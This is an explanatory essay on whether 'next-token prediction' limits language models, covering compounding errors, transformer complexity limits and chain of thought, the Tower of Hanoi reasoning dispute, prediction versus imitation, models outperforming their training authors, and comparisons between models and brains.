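In 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues showed that correcting errors at each step can let a language model complete a very long task. They used a small OpenAI model to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which one moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model produced a single move from the current position, and a program repeated the call until one move led by a set number of votes. The system finished without an error. If each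 move had a one-in-a-thousand chance of an uncorrected error, the odds against finishing without one would be more than 10^450 to one. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and divided the task into single moves themselves, so the result is evidence of what people can build around a model rather than what a model can do alone.

Models now also write long proofs in research mathematics, where one bad step can ruin everything that follows. LeCun's formula describes what happens when nothing corrects the errors. But it sets no fixed limit on output length, because how long an output can be depends on the error rate and on the checking, and engineers can improve both.

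### What one pass through the network can compute

LeCun's second complaint, which doesn't depend on errors, is that a language model does the same amount of computation for every token, whether the question is easy, hard or impossible to answer. People, by contrast, spend longer on harder problems.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved a formal version of this kind of complaint in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all positions in the text at the same time. A longer text therefore adds parallel work but no sequential steps. This parallelism makes transformers fast to train on many processors, but Merrill and Sabharwal suspected that any equally parallel design would have similar limits.

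Merrill and Sabharwal compared transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each turn some yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no output. A circuit's depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve using gates that check whether enough of their inputs are "yes". The number of gates may grow with the length of the input, but only polynomially, for example as its square or cube. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that such circuits can imitate any transformer that answers immediately, provided that the numbers inside it have a realistic precision. A transformer that answers immediately can therefore solve only problems in TC⁰.

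TC⁰ includes sorting and the multiplication of long numbers. It probably excludes problems in which each step needs the result of the one before. For example, suppose there are five cups in a row with a ball under one of them, and a long list of swaps such as "second and fourth". The normal way to find the ball is to follow the swaps in order. Complexity theorists believe that no circuit of fixed depth can find the ball for lists of every length, though nobody has proved it.

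The theorem applies only to inputs above some unspecified size, so a big transformer may handle 50 swaps and fail at 5,000. It also covers only exact solutions, and a model may do well with approximate ones. Merrill and Sabharwal noted that their proof does not cover a model that reads its own earlier output, which is how chatbots normally work.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), the same two researchers worked out what reading one's own output adds. A chain of thought is intermediate working that a model writes before its answer. In the cup problem, the model can write down the ball's position after every swap. Each new token then requires only the last position and the next swap, which is easy to handle in one pass. Their general proof has the transformer imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, using one written token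 for each step of the machine. The gain depends on how much the model may write:

| Tokens of working for an input of length *n* | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most the problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Slightly more at best, with no known practical example |
| About *n* | Also every task of tracking a fixed set of states, such as the cups |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

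Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that transformers continue to gain power when they can write more tokens. If a transformer may write a number of tokens proportional to *r*(*n*), where *r*(*n*) is at least *n*, then raising that budget to *r*(*n*)^1.01, or to any other power above 1, lets it solve problems that no transformer could solve within the smaller budget. Computer scientists have known since the 1960s that ordinary programs can likewise solve more problems when given more running time.

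With enough intermediate steps, a transformer is no more limited than other computers. Problems that need more than polynomial time remain out of reach, as they do for any machine limited to polynomial time. The amount of computation can still be prohibitive, since every token takes a full pass through the network. The proofs also use simplified versions of the network, and they show only that suitable parameters exist, which training may not find. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, stress that small choices, such as how attention weighs different positions or how precise the numbers are, can change what a transformer is able to compute.

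The one-pass limit comes from the network's fixed depth, so it too has little to do with prediction. A transformer that learned from rewards or from chess games would have the same limit, and a network of another design could avoid it even if trained only to predict the next word.

LeCun partly acknowledged the way around the limit on the podcast, when he said that a model's total computation is proportional to the number of tokens it produces. He expected systems that plan before answering to exist soon, but with a design extremely different from that of autoregressive models. Six months later OpenAI released o1, an autoregressive model trained with reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. LeCun had also called searching through possible texts horribly inefficient compared with searching in an abstract internal space. He may be right that it is inefficient, but that does not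 put a ceiling on what a model can achieve.

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out any reasoning. GPT-5.5 correctly answered about half of the questions that take a person three minutes. The task length at which models reach that success rate has doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019, with a wide margin of error. An earlier study of software tasks, in which models could write out their reasoning, found a doubling time of 182 days. The two trends separate after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues attribute most of the progress since then to written reasoning, which the theorem does not limit. Models have also improved at answering in a single pass, which the theorem allows.

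### Rules that hold for every case

Gary Marcus thinks the problem lies in how neural networks generalise. In Hoffmann's interview *'Not on the Best Path'*, Marcus describes an experiment he published in 1998. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers as examples. They copied new even numbers correctly but failed systematically on odd ones. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the networks had never had to produce a 1 in the last place.

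Someone who knows the rule *f*(*x*) = *x* can apply it to any number, because *x* is a variable that can take any value. According to Marcus, networks only approximate a function near their training examples, and more data widens that range without giving them the rule. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* notes that Marcus accepts that language models have rich internal representations but considers these the wrong kind for systematic reasoning. He wants hybrid systems, known as neurosymbolic AI, in which networks recognise patterns and classical programs carry out explicit rules.

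His 1998 experiment is weaker support than it first seems. "Copy the number" and "copy the number, but end with 0" fit the training examples equally well. People prefer the first rule because they bring expectations that the small networks lacked. Transformers are also better equipped for copying, since attention can copy whatever token is at an earlier position. Researchers have run many experiments to test how far transformers follow rules on unfamiliar material.

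In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Tom McCoy and colleagues reasoned that a system trained to predict likely text should do worse when the correct answer is unlikely text, even if likelihood has no bearing on the task. To test this, they had GPT-4 decode messages in which every letter was shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It succeeded 51 percent of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 13 percent when it was an improbable one. GPT-4 was also better at multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31.

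The same group tested o1 in 2024. On unusual versions of familiar tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letters of words, o1 did far better. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 percent for the least probable answers to 92 percent for the most probable, and it wrote longer reasoning for the improbable ones. A program that applied the rule to each letter would show neither difference. But o1 still decoded nearly half of the improbable messages, which a system that could only repeat familiar text could not do.

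In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 got 59 percent of problems right when multiplying two three-digit numbers, 4 percent with two four-digit numbers and none with two five-digit numbers. They then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It solved almost all problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training included worked steps. They concluded that the models match fragments of calculations they have seen instead of learning the procedure. Multiplication is in TC⁰, so the one-pass limit doesn't explain the failure, and Marcus's explanation fits better.

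Later models could multiply longer numbers. Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, tested models on numbers of up to 20 digits. GPT-4o struggled beyond four digits. In 2024, o1 had decent accuracy up to nine, and in early 2025 o3-mini managed about thirteen. None of them had mastered the schoolbook algorithm, which works at any length. But a limit that rose from three digits to about thirteen in two years is poor evidence for a fixed ceiling. In practice, a model can also use a calculator.

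### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

The best-known test is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), in which Parshin Shojaee and colleagues gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle of adjustable difficulty, including the Tower of Hanoi. On that puzzle, the models did well with few disks, but their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight. With eight disks, which take 255 moves, the first mistake typically came around move 40. With ten disks, it came within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves. As the puzzles got too hard, the models also wrote less reasoning instead of more.

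Marcus wrote in *A knockout blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM) that the results confirmed what he had argued since 1998, that these systems can't reason reliably beyond their training distribution. Critics replied that some of the puzzles were unfair. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some versions of Apple's river-crossing puzzle, in which people have to cross in a small boat, have no solution. This is a real flaw, but it doesn't affect the Hanoi results.

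A different reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), argued that writing out thousands of moves tests whether a model will produce a long answer in a set format more than whether it can reason. When asked for a short program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, several of the leading models of the time answered with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus dismisses a widely shared reply, apparently this one, as AI-generated, full of errors and written as a joke. The program test is still informative, but less than it seems, because the models could have remembered the recursive solution, which is in many textbooks.

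Apple's researchers rejected the idea that the models had simply run out of room, because the first mistakes came long before the limit. But early mistakes are also what a steady error rate would produce. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so a modest error rate per move looks like a sudden collapse when one plots success against disks:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no error at 1% per move | Chance of no error at 0.01% per move |
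|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 98.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 97.5% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 90% |

If a model makes errors on 1 percent of moves, its first mistake comes after 100 moves on average, roughly where Apple found the collapse. Compounding small errors could therefore explain the result even if unfamiliarity played no part.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this more carefully by asking models for the first *c* moves of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, with the disks labelled in random order so that a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy again collapsed when *c* was large, but the results fitted a formula for small random errors that accumulate, and the paper concludes that the models' reasoning had not failed. The formula also fitted results on a problem from *Faith and Fate*, even when the prompt included the full algorithm. *Empirical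 Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses nine families of puzzles, also links the collapse in Tower of Hanoi to local errors that compound, but treats the collapse as a limit on how long a model can keep track of the puzzle's state.

*LEAD* (2026) helps separate these explanations. It gives models the best strategy and has them write each move and the resulting position, so that a badly chosen move can be distinguished from a badly recorded one. It also runs each step separately, showing the model only the current position. This prevents confusion from earlier working, but it also keeps the model from noticing and undoing an earlier mistake.

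In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus answers that people invented computers to do repetitive calculation without errors, and that general AI should be an advance on those computers. This is a good reason not to have a language model carry out a long algorithm by hand when a short program would do, but it doesn't show that the model can't reason about unfamiliar problems.

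Marcus says a 2026 study from Tufts University vindicates Apple. The study compared a hybrid system with purely neural vision-language-action models, relatives of language models that control robots. On a three-block puzzle, the hybrid succeeded 95 percent of the time and the best of the other models 34 percent. On a four-block version that was new to the hybrid, it succeeded 78 percent of the time and the others never did. The purely neural models did badly even with three blocks, though, so a failure to generalize to new cases explains only part of their trouble. The hybrid was also purpose-built, as Marcus acknowledges.

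Marcus has since claimed a larger success for his side. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he argues that Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, with a core of ordinary code containing 486 branch points. He says the same of any language model that runs programs. This is partly right, since running a program gives exact results that the network alone can't guarantee. But AutoGPT put GPT-4 inside a loop of ordinary code in 2023 and often got stuck, so the loop can't be the whole explanation. And if a language model that writes and runs its own code counts as neurosymbolic, Marcus's argument limits only the network alone and no longer limits most of the products that people use.

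### Where failures should still appear

The firmest prediction comes from the one-pass limit. Unless complexity theorists are mistaken about TC⁰, a model that has to answer immediately must start to make mistakes once the list of cup swaps is long enough. A larger model may handle longer lists, but further training can't remove the failure. Letting the model write down the ball's position can remove it.

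If LeCun is right, accuracy will fall with length wherever nothing corrects the errors. The Hanoi tests show this, but the rate differs between systems and has to be measured. If Marcus is right, models should be less accurate on unfamiliar problems than on familiar ones, even when the unfamiliar problems are no longer or harder. McCoy's cipher tests this, and o1 still showed the gap in 2024. If the gap closed in a model working without a calculator or any other program, that would count against Marcus.

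## The view that predicting text well requires modelling what produced it

LeCun and Marcus look for limits in how a language model computes its answers. Other researchers start from the training task and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that, past a certain point, a model can get better at predicting the next token only by learning about whatever produced the text, including the people who wrote it and the events they were describing. If so, a model that "only predicts the next word" is doing a task that no person could do perfectly, and training on text written by people doesn't limit it to human ability.

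### Text that is harder to predict than to write

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, gave the best-known example in March 2023, the day after GPT-4's release. In Thompson's transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he describes a detective novel with a complicated plot and many clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and is about to name the murderer, and the reader has to predict the name. If there are eight suspects, a reader who ignored the plot could give each a probability of only 0.125. To do better, the reader has to use information from the clues. This part is easier for novelists, who can choose the murderer first and plant the clues afterwards.

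Sutskever called text "a projection of the world". In his view, a network that predicts text accurately has to learn a compressed representation of people, their motives and the situations they are in. He pointed out that text-only models can report that red is closer to orange than to blue, though they have never seen anything. He said that visual information leaks into text slowly, so people need other sources because they hear perhaps a billion words in a lifetime. A network that reads trillions of words can still learn a lot. This contradicts Bender and Koller's view that adding text doesn't help, at least for tasks such as giving advice on matching paint, where getting such relations right is enough.

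Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about advanced AI, put the argument in its most general form. His *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) argues that predicting all the text on the internet can take more intelligence than any of its writers had. For example, a web page might list products of two primes, each followed by its factors. To write "8,051, 83, 97", a person picks 83 and 97 and multiplies them. A predictor gets 8,051 first and has to factor it, which becomes far harder as the numbers grow. Yudkowsky's other example is a list of hashes, each followed by the text that produced it. A hash function turns a text into a short string, and cryptographers design such functions so that nobody can recover the text from the string. Anyone with a computer can produce such a pair in a moment, but predicting the text from the hash would require breaking the function.

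Ordinary text has the same property in a milder form. Scientists write a paper's results section after doing the experiment, so they only have to report what happened, while a predictor has to anticipate it. Journalists report events that perhaps nobody could have foreseen. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026), a newsletter post, borrows an example from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in which doctors keep case notes on a disease that nobody understands. They write that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later had a fever. To predict "fever" reliably from the earlier notes, a model would need something like a theory of the disease, which the doctors don't have.

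Williamson makes the same point with two passages that each have a word missing. The first is the opening of a 1909 algebra book, about a monkey called Genius, and many words would fit the gap. Williamson thinks this is what most people imagine when they hear about next-token prediction. The second comes from the middle of a proof in Robin Hartshorne's graduate textbook *Algebraic Geometry*, and the missing token is the name of a point. A mathematician can tell from the wording that some point belongs there, but to be almost certain which one, the reader has to know some geometry and follow the argument from the previous page.

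Williamson concludes that a next-token task can require any amount of understanding, and that a system very good at the task "necessarily has some sort of understanding". Bender would reject the second claim, as she does for translation. Whoever is right, a system that reliably filled such gaps in unfamiliar proofs would have a useful mathematical ability. The proofs must be unfamiliar because a model may have memorised a famous textbook.

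### Predictors and imitators

Yudkowsky's title contrasts predicting people with imitating them. Training rewards a model for predicting the mistakes people make in a text. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who knows someone well enough to guess which errors they will make, and who then performs those errors on stage. She need not be as error-prone as the person she is playing. In his most extreme case, a person makes up the nonsense words "morvelkainen bloombla ringa", and a mind that has read everything they ever posted assigns a 20 percent probability to "mongo" as the next word. Yudkowsky adds that GPTs were not at this level.

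Yudkowsky draws two further conclusions: that the training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking as people do. Several commenters accepted that performance on the task isn't capped at human level but disputed these conclusions. One replied that people also face open-ended tasks, since a more intelligent person can always predict or achieve more. Comparing the difficulty of two such tasks makes little sense unless one specifies how well each has to be done. Yudkowsky affirmed a narrower reading, that the prediction task leaves room to do better than humans do. Another commenter pointed out that the post's title is about what GPTs are, while its argument is only about their training task.

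The second commenter is right, and the contrast between predicting and imitating is also less sharp than the title suggests. A child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one will write 52 − 38 = 26. The simplest way to predict the child's next answer is to carry out the same faulty procedure, so a good predictor may well contain an imitator. Much of what a model can do may arise this way. A model that has learned to predict the useful reasoning steps people write out can also use those steps, and they lead to correct conclusions for the same reason they do for people.

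A base model's output can understate its ability. If the text so far reads like a careless student's work, the best prediction is more careless work. Getting better answers out of the model depends on how people use its predictions.

### Whether a model can outperform its authors

In 2023, Sutskever disagreed when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put to him a version of the popular claim that a model trained to copy people can at best match them. He said that one could ask a good enough model what a person of great insight and ability would do, even if no such person exists. The model would work this out from what it had learned about how ordinary people's thoughts and traits lead to their behaviour. He expected this to work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". But ordinary writers produce most texts that claim to record the thoughts of a superhuman genius, so the most accurate prediction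 of such a text could be good science fiction.

A less speculative way for a model to outperform the people it learned from is to cancel out their mistakes. Suppose that in some chess position every player finds the best move 40 percent of the time and otherwise picks one of six worse moves, each 10 percent of the time. A model that has learned these probabilities exactly and samples its moves from them is also right 40 percent of the time. If it always picks the most likely move instead, it is right every time. Over ten such positions, a player would find all the best moves about once in 10,000 attempts, while the model would find them on every attempt.

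Programs usually control this choice with a setting called the temperature. At temperature 1, the program draws from the model's own probabilities. At 0.5, it squares them and rescales them to add up to 1, which favours the likelier moves, and near 0 it almost always takes the likeliest. This helps only if the right move is the most popular one. Suppose instead that half of the players' moves are the same tempting mistake, 40 percent are the best move and 10 percent are some third move:

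| How the program picks a move | Right, if mistakes are scattered | Right, if most mistakes are the same |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 40% | 40% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 73% | 38% |
| Always the likeliest move | 100% | 0% |

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this with real chess games. They first proved that the popular claim is correct under certain conditions. If every expert is equally likely to have produced any given example, a model that matches the data perfectly and samples at temperature 1 scores exactly the average of the experts, so it can't beat the best of them. They also showed that lowering the temperature has the effect of a majority vote. The model can then beat the best expert when the experts' errors are random, or when different experts are good at different positions and guess at random elsewhere. It can even beat a single expert who sometimes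 moves at random.

The researchers trained transformers with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in written records of chess games from the website Lichess. They collected about a billion games from 2023. They trained each model only on games by players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500, depending on the model. The models had no access to the rules, the board or the players' ratings. Each model played 300 games against three levels of the chess engine Stockfish, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

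At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. At temperature 1, neither beat the players it had learned from. A rating of 1500 is modest, slightly below the weakest Stockfish level in the test, but it is about 500 points above the best player in the first model's data. In that model's games, the lower temperature raised the share of moves matching Stockfish's first choice from 23 to 30 percent. The estimated chance of winning rose by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. Zhang and colleagues think that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at a key moment, and that the vote removes many of these blunders.

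The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating. Zhang and colleagues suspect that those players were too alike. They measured how varied the moves were in common positions and found less variety at higher ratings. They say a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random errors. Stronger amateurs presumably share more of their misjudgements, and voting can't remove shared misjudgements.

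Zhang and colleagues stress that their result shows a model can remove human errors, not that it can find solutions beyond human experts. This is fair, but "voting" makes what the model did sound simpler than it was. After about the sixteenth move, most positions occurred only once in the data, so the model usually had no set of recorded moves to count. It had to estimate how players would move in positions that none of them had faced, and its estimates were good enough to beat them.

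In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a group that overlaps with the first, studied what happens when a model learns from experts who know different things. They invented a world of fictional people and places and generated text from simulated experts who each knew part of it. When each expert knew a random 20 percent of the facts and was wrong about the rest, a model trained on text from 100 of them answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, it did about as well as a single expert.

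Beating the experts doesn't always require a low temperature. Suppose a lawyer is right about 90 percent of legal questions and 30 percent of cryptography questions, and a cryptographer the reverse, so that each is right 60 percent of the time across both fields. If each writes 80 percent of the text in their own field, a model that samples at temperature 1 is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78 percent of the time. If they write equally often about both fields, the model only ties with them at 60 percent, and if each writes 80 percent of the text in the other's field, it drops to 42 percent. Abreu and colleagues proved that the general condition for two experts is that whoever is better on a question also tends to be the one who writes about it. In their simulations, the model became almost perfect even when each expert knew only 1 or 10 percent of the facts, as long as there were enough experts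 and they wrote mostly about what they knew. On the web, this condition holds better for cryptography than for nutrition.

The hardest test used questions that no single expert could answer. If one expert knows where a person was born and another knows who is mayor of that town, a model that learned from both might name the mayor of the person's birthplace. Abreu and colleagues trained a model with a billion parameters on single facts and on 80,000 combined facts that individual experts knew. It recalled single facts almost perfectly but correctly answered only 34 percent of the questions that combined knowledge from different experts. Guessing from which names and relations tend to occur together would have scored 20 percent. When the model could write down the intermediate step, it scored more than 60 percent. Abreu and colleagues point out that this is an easier kind of task, because each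 step needs only one expert's knowledge.

Models can therefore outperform every author in their training data by averaging out errors, drawing on the right author for each topic and, less reliably, combining what different authors know. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework leaves out the discovery of new skills. Neither study tested such discovery, which would matter most for the claim that a language model can never do something original.

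### From the task to the trained model

Yudkowsky's argument proves that the training task doesn't cap a model at the level of the people who wrote the text. Training rewards better predictions as long as improvement is possible, even after the model has surpassed those people. This refutes the claim that a model must stop at human level because humans wrote the internet. It leaves open whether any actual model gets that far. His clearest examples are tasks at which nobody expects a model to succeed. Training rewards breaking a hash function just as it rewards finishing a proverb, but gradient descent can't reach that ability through small improvements. A commenter on the post imagined a game of rock-paper-scissors in which a player sees an encrypted version of the opponent's next move. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but a program that wins a third of its games hasn't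 learned to do that.

A network's design can also prevent it from doing what the task demands. Yudkowsky notes that GPT-4 has to predict, in at most a couple of hundred steps, text that people may have spent days on. He uses this to show how demanding the task is, but it also illustrates the one-pass limit, which rewarding better predictions cannot remove.

The reward for hard predictions is also very small. If a model raises its probability for the murderer's name from 0.125 to 0.9, its loss on that token falls from 2.08 to 0.11. Over a novel of 100,000 tokens, this lowers the average loss by about 0.00002. Raising its probability from 0.50 to 0.51 on every tenth token would lower the average a hundred times as much. One would therefore expect a model to learn grammar and common phrases long before it learns to follow a plot. But keeping track of who knew what and who was where also improves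 predictions on other texts, so the gains add up across the training data.

A model can improve its predictions somewhat by using shortcuts, without modelling what produced the text. It may guess the murderer because mystery writers like to choose the least likely suspect, or predict a fever because "cough" and "fever" often appear together. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* reports asking one of Meta's old Llama models how many faces each half of a cube has. It answered three, which is half of six. If the cut is parallel to one side, the right answer is six, which the post reports a modern model gets. According to the post, a language model eventually has to replace such associations with a model of the world to keep improving its predictions. That is plausible for questions about cubes, where the association gives the wrong answer, but training does little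 to replace a shortcut that is nearly always right.

Some text can't be predicted from what comes before it, and even the best possible predictor of such text may contain no model of its source. For a list of fair lottery draws, the best prediction gives every remaining number the same probability, which requires no knowledge of how the machine works. Similarly, no theory of a disease could predict a patient's fever from doctors' notes that leave out whatever determines it. The claim that good prediction requires a model of the source therefore holds only where the context carries enough information about the source to make such a model useful.

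A language model can also beat people at its training task and still do poorly on some hard problems. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues had people and language models predict the next token of ordinary web text, and the people did worse than even a small version of GPT-3. But the largest GPT-3 was still poor at long sums. A model can predict better than people on average by being slightly better on a great many easy tokens, so its average score is little evidence of how well it predicts the difficult ones.

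In *Words as Difference Makers*, the philosopher of science Wolfgang Pietsch (2026) proposes a way that training could get from word patterns to causes. He compares training to an experiment in which someone changes one condition at a time and watches what happens. A huge collection of text contains many passages that differ in only a few features. A feature makes a difference if the next word changes when it does, and is irrelevant if the next word stays the same. This would explain why models need so much text from so many contexts. Pietsch starts from the fact that models predict well and asks what kind of reasoning could account for it, so his proposal is better as an explanation of their success than as evidence that they have found causes.

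He adds that the causal structure in the text matches that of the world only if the training text is well chosen. Unlike an experimenter, a model cannot choose which conditions to vary and depends on what people happened to write down. Suppose the doctors test only farmers for the new virus. The word "farmer" will then make "tested positive" more likely to appear in the notes, even if farmers catch the virus no more often than anyone else. A model could predict those notes very well and still give bad advice about who is at risk.

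## The comparison with brains, which are also physical processes

Many people answer "it's just statistics" by comparing language models with brains. They say that a brain is just cells exchanging chemicals, yet people reason and make discoveries. If a dull description of a system's parts could show that the system is incapable of such things, people would be incapable of them too. This is an argument by parity, which holds two cases to the same standard.

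### A rule that proves too much

"Just statistics" counts against a model's ability only if one accepts a general rule, which is step 2 here:

1. A language model does nothing but arithmetic, with numbers that training adjusted to predict text.
2. If one can describe everything a system's parts do without mentioning reasoning, the system can't reason.
3. So a language model can't reason.

Step 2 should also apply to brains. A neuron fires when signals from other neurons push its voltage past a threshold. It then releases chemicals that make further neurons more or less likely to fire. Evolution shaped the brain's overall arrangement, and experience adjusts the connections. We can describe all this without mentioning reasoning, so step 2 implies that people can't reason. But people can reason, so step 2 is false. The argument about language models therefore fails, though its conclusion may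 still be true.

The mistake is to infer what a system cannot do from what its parts are. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call this the Redescription Fallacy. They compare it to saying that a piano can't produce harmony because it is only hammers striking strings. They add that such an argument works only with evidence that this kind of system is inherently incapable of the task. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof provides such evidence for the one-pass limit on transformers, but nobody has proved anything similar from the fact that language models are statistical.

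The comparison with brains doesn't answer every objection to machine intelligence. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up replies that a large team wrote in advance for anything a person might say. Most philosophers agree that this machine would not be intelligent. Pointing out that people are physical processes too would not rebut this, because people don't answer from a list. Calling a system "just a lookup table" is a claim about how it is organised, which may be true or false, whereas "just arithmetic" is true of every computer program. Millière and Buckner suggest starting from the assumption that a language model is such a table and then looking for evidence against it, which they think exists.

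People and language models can make the same mistakes. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, give the example of asking how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. People readily answer "two", though the Ark was Noah's, and early language models often did the same. Nobody concludes from this that people are unable to check a question for errors, so the slip alone can't prove that a model is unable to. A broad pattern of failure can be stronger evidence. A student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's has probably memorised the tutor's questions. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that neither a model's failures nor its training history gives a decisive case against its having any mental states, though they are more cautious about conscious experience. Frequent errors are still a problem for someone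 who relies on a model's answers, whatever the explanation.

### Leibniz's mill

The intuition behind "just" is much older than computers. In *The Monadology* (1714), the philosopher and mathematician Leibniz imagined a machine that could think and perceive, enlarged until a person could walk inside it like a mill. A visitor would see parts pushing one another and nothing that explains a perception. As Lodge (2014) explains, Leibniz concludes that only something without parts can perceive, which rules out any machine. Philosophers still disagree about how the argument works. According to Duncan's *Leibniz’s Mill Arguments Against Materialism*, some think it depends on the claim that mechanisms can't explain perception, and others think it depends on the unity of a conscious mind.

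A visitor to an enlarged brain would also find nothing that looks like a thought. Leibniz would have accepted this, since he held that no arrangement of matter thinks. The parity argument doesn't work against someone who shares his view, but it does work against people who believe that brains think and still treat the absence of visible thoughts inside a machine as proof that the machine can't think.

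Leibniz's argument was about perception. He knew machines could calculate, and he designed one that could multiply and divide. A visitor inside an enlarged version would see only turning wheels, none of which could multiply by itself, but the machine would still give the right product.

### Alexander's levels

The blogger Scott Alexander published a more detailed version in February 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He was replying to readers of The Argument's essay on the parrot metaphor. They accepted that chatbots have had further training, but objected that this only adds layers to a machine that basically predicts the next token. Alexander thinks this confuses the process that shaped a system with what the system does. He compares people and models at several levels:

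| Level | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| The outer process that designs the learner | Evolution, which favours survival and reproduction | Companies, which want profitable products |
| The way the learner learns | Predicting the next sensory input | Predicting the next token |
| What learning produces | Knowledge and methods, such as "tigers often pounce" or carrying the one | Probably knowledge and methods of a similar kind |
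| How the system encodes them | Patterns of activity in neurons | Patterns in long lists of numbers |

Evolution could not put everything a person needs to know into the genome, such as the words of their language or their mother's face, so it produced brains that learn. According to Alexander, they learn largely by predicting what they will see, hear and feel next, and adjusting when they are wrong. A child learns addition partly because it helps them predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". But an adult working out a sum isn't trying to predict a teacher or to reproduce, although evolution and predictive learning both shaped the brain that does the sum. Alexander also gives the example of a monk who takes a vow of celibacy, even though evolution shaped his brain for having children.

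Alexander thinks "next-token predictor" describes well how a model learns, but he thinks people learn by predicting too. At the level of what this learning produces, people do ordinary mathematics, and he expects that models do as well. At the lowest level, the mechanisms look strange in both. Anthropic researchers found that one of the company's Claude models tracks its position in a line of text with spiral patterns in a six-dimensional space, and neuroscientists have described doughnut-shaped patterns in the activity of brain cells that track location. Someone who says that people really think while models only predict is comparing people at one level with models at another.

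The comparison explains the mistake well, but it can't show that a model has learned the same kinds of methods as people. A network may have learned shortcuts that predict text nearly as well. Alexander writes only that the inside of a model "probably" looks like a world model.

The levels also leave out how the two systems differ after learning. A trained model still produces its answers through next-token probabilities, whereas people don't seem to speak by listing the probabilities of all the words they might say. This difference concerns the form of the output and doesn't limit the computation that leads up to it.

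The process that shapes a system can leave it with weaknesses. Evolution gave people an appetite for sugar that served their ancestors better than it serves them. In the cipher tests by McCoy and colleagues, o1 was less accurate when the hidden message was an improbable sentence, as one might expect of a system that learned by predicting text. Alexander expects people and models to have different strengths and weaknesses because they learned from different prediction tasks.

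### Whether brains learn by predicting

Alexander's account of how people learn comes from a theory called predictive coding. *A neuro-cognitive model of comprehension based on prediction and unification* describes the brain as working in layers, from raw sensation at the bottom to abstract information at the top. Higher layers send predictions down. At each stage, the brain compares the prediction with the sensory signal, and the difference, called the prediction error, travels through the layers and corrects later predictions. If someone hears "better late than", a high layer might predict a proverb, a lower layer the word "never", and a still lower layer the sound "n".

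According to the theory, the brain also learns by changing itself so that it makes smaller errors in future. Pretraining is similar, but a language model's training program measures the error only at the output, on the next token, and works out from there how to change every layer. When people use the finished model, nothing measures the error. Antonello (2026), in *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, calls predictive coding one of the most prominent theories of how the brain learns, but says the question is still open.

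Language models have given neuroscientists a new way to look for such predictions. Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, compared 43 models with recordings from people who were reading or listening. They gave each model the same sentences, used part of the data to fit a formula to predict brain activity from the model's internal numbers, and tested the formula on the rest. A large version of GPT-2 did best overall. It predicted two of the three sets of recordings about as well as the noise in them allowed, though for those two sets even a perfect predictor would have had correlations of only 0.32 and 0.17. On the third set, it reached only 32 percent of the limit set by noise.

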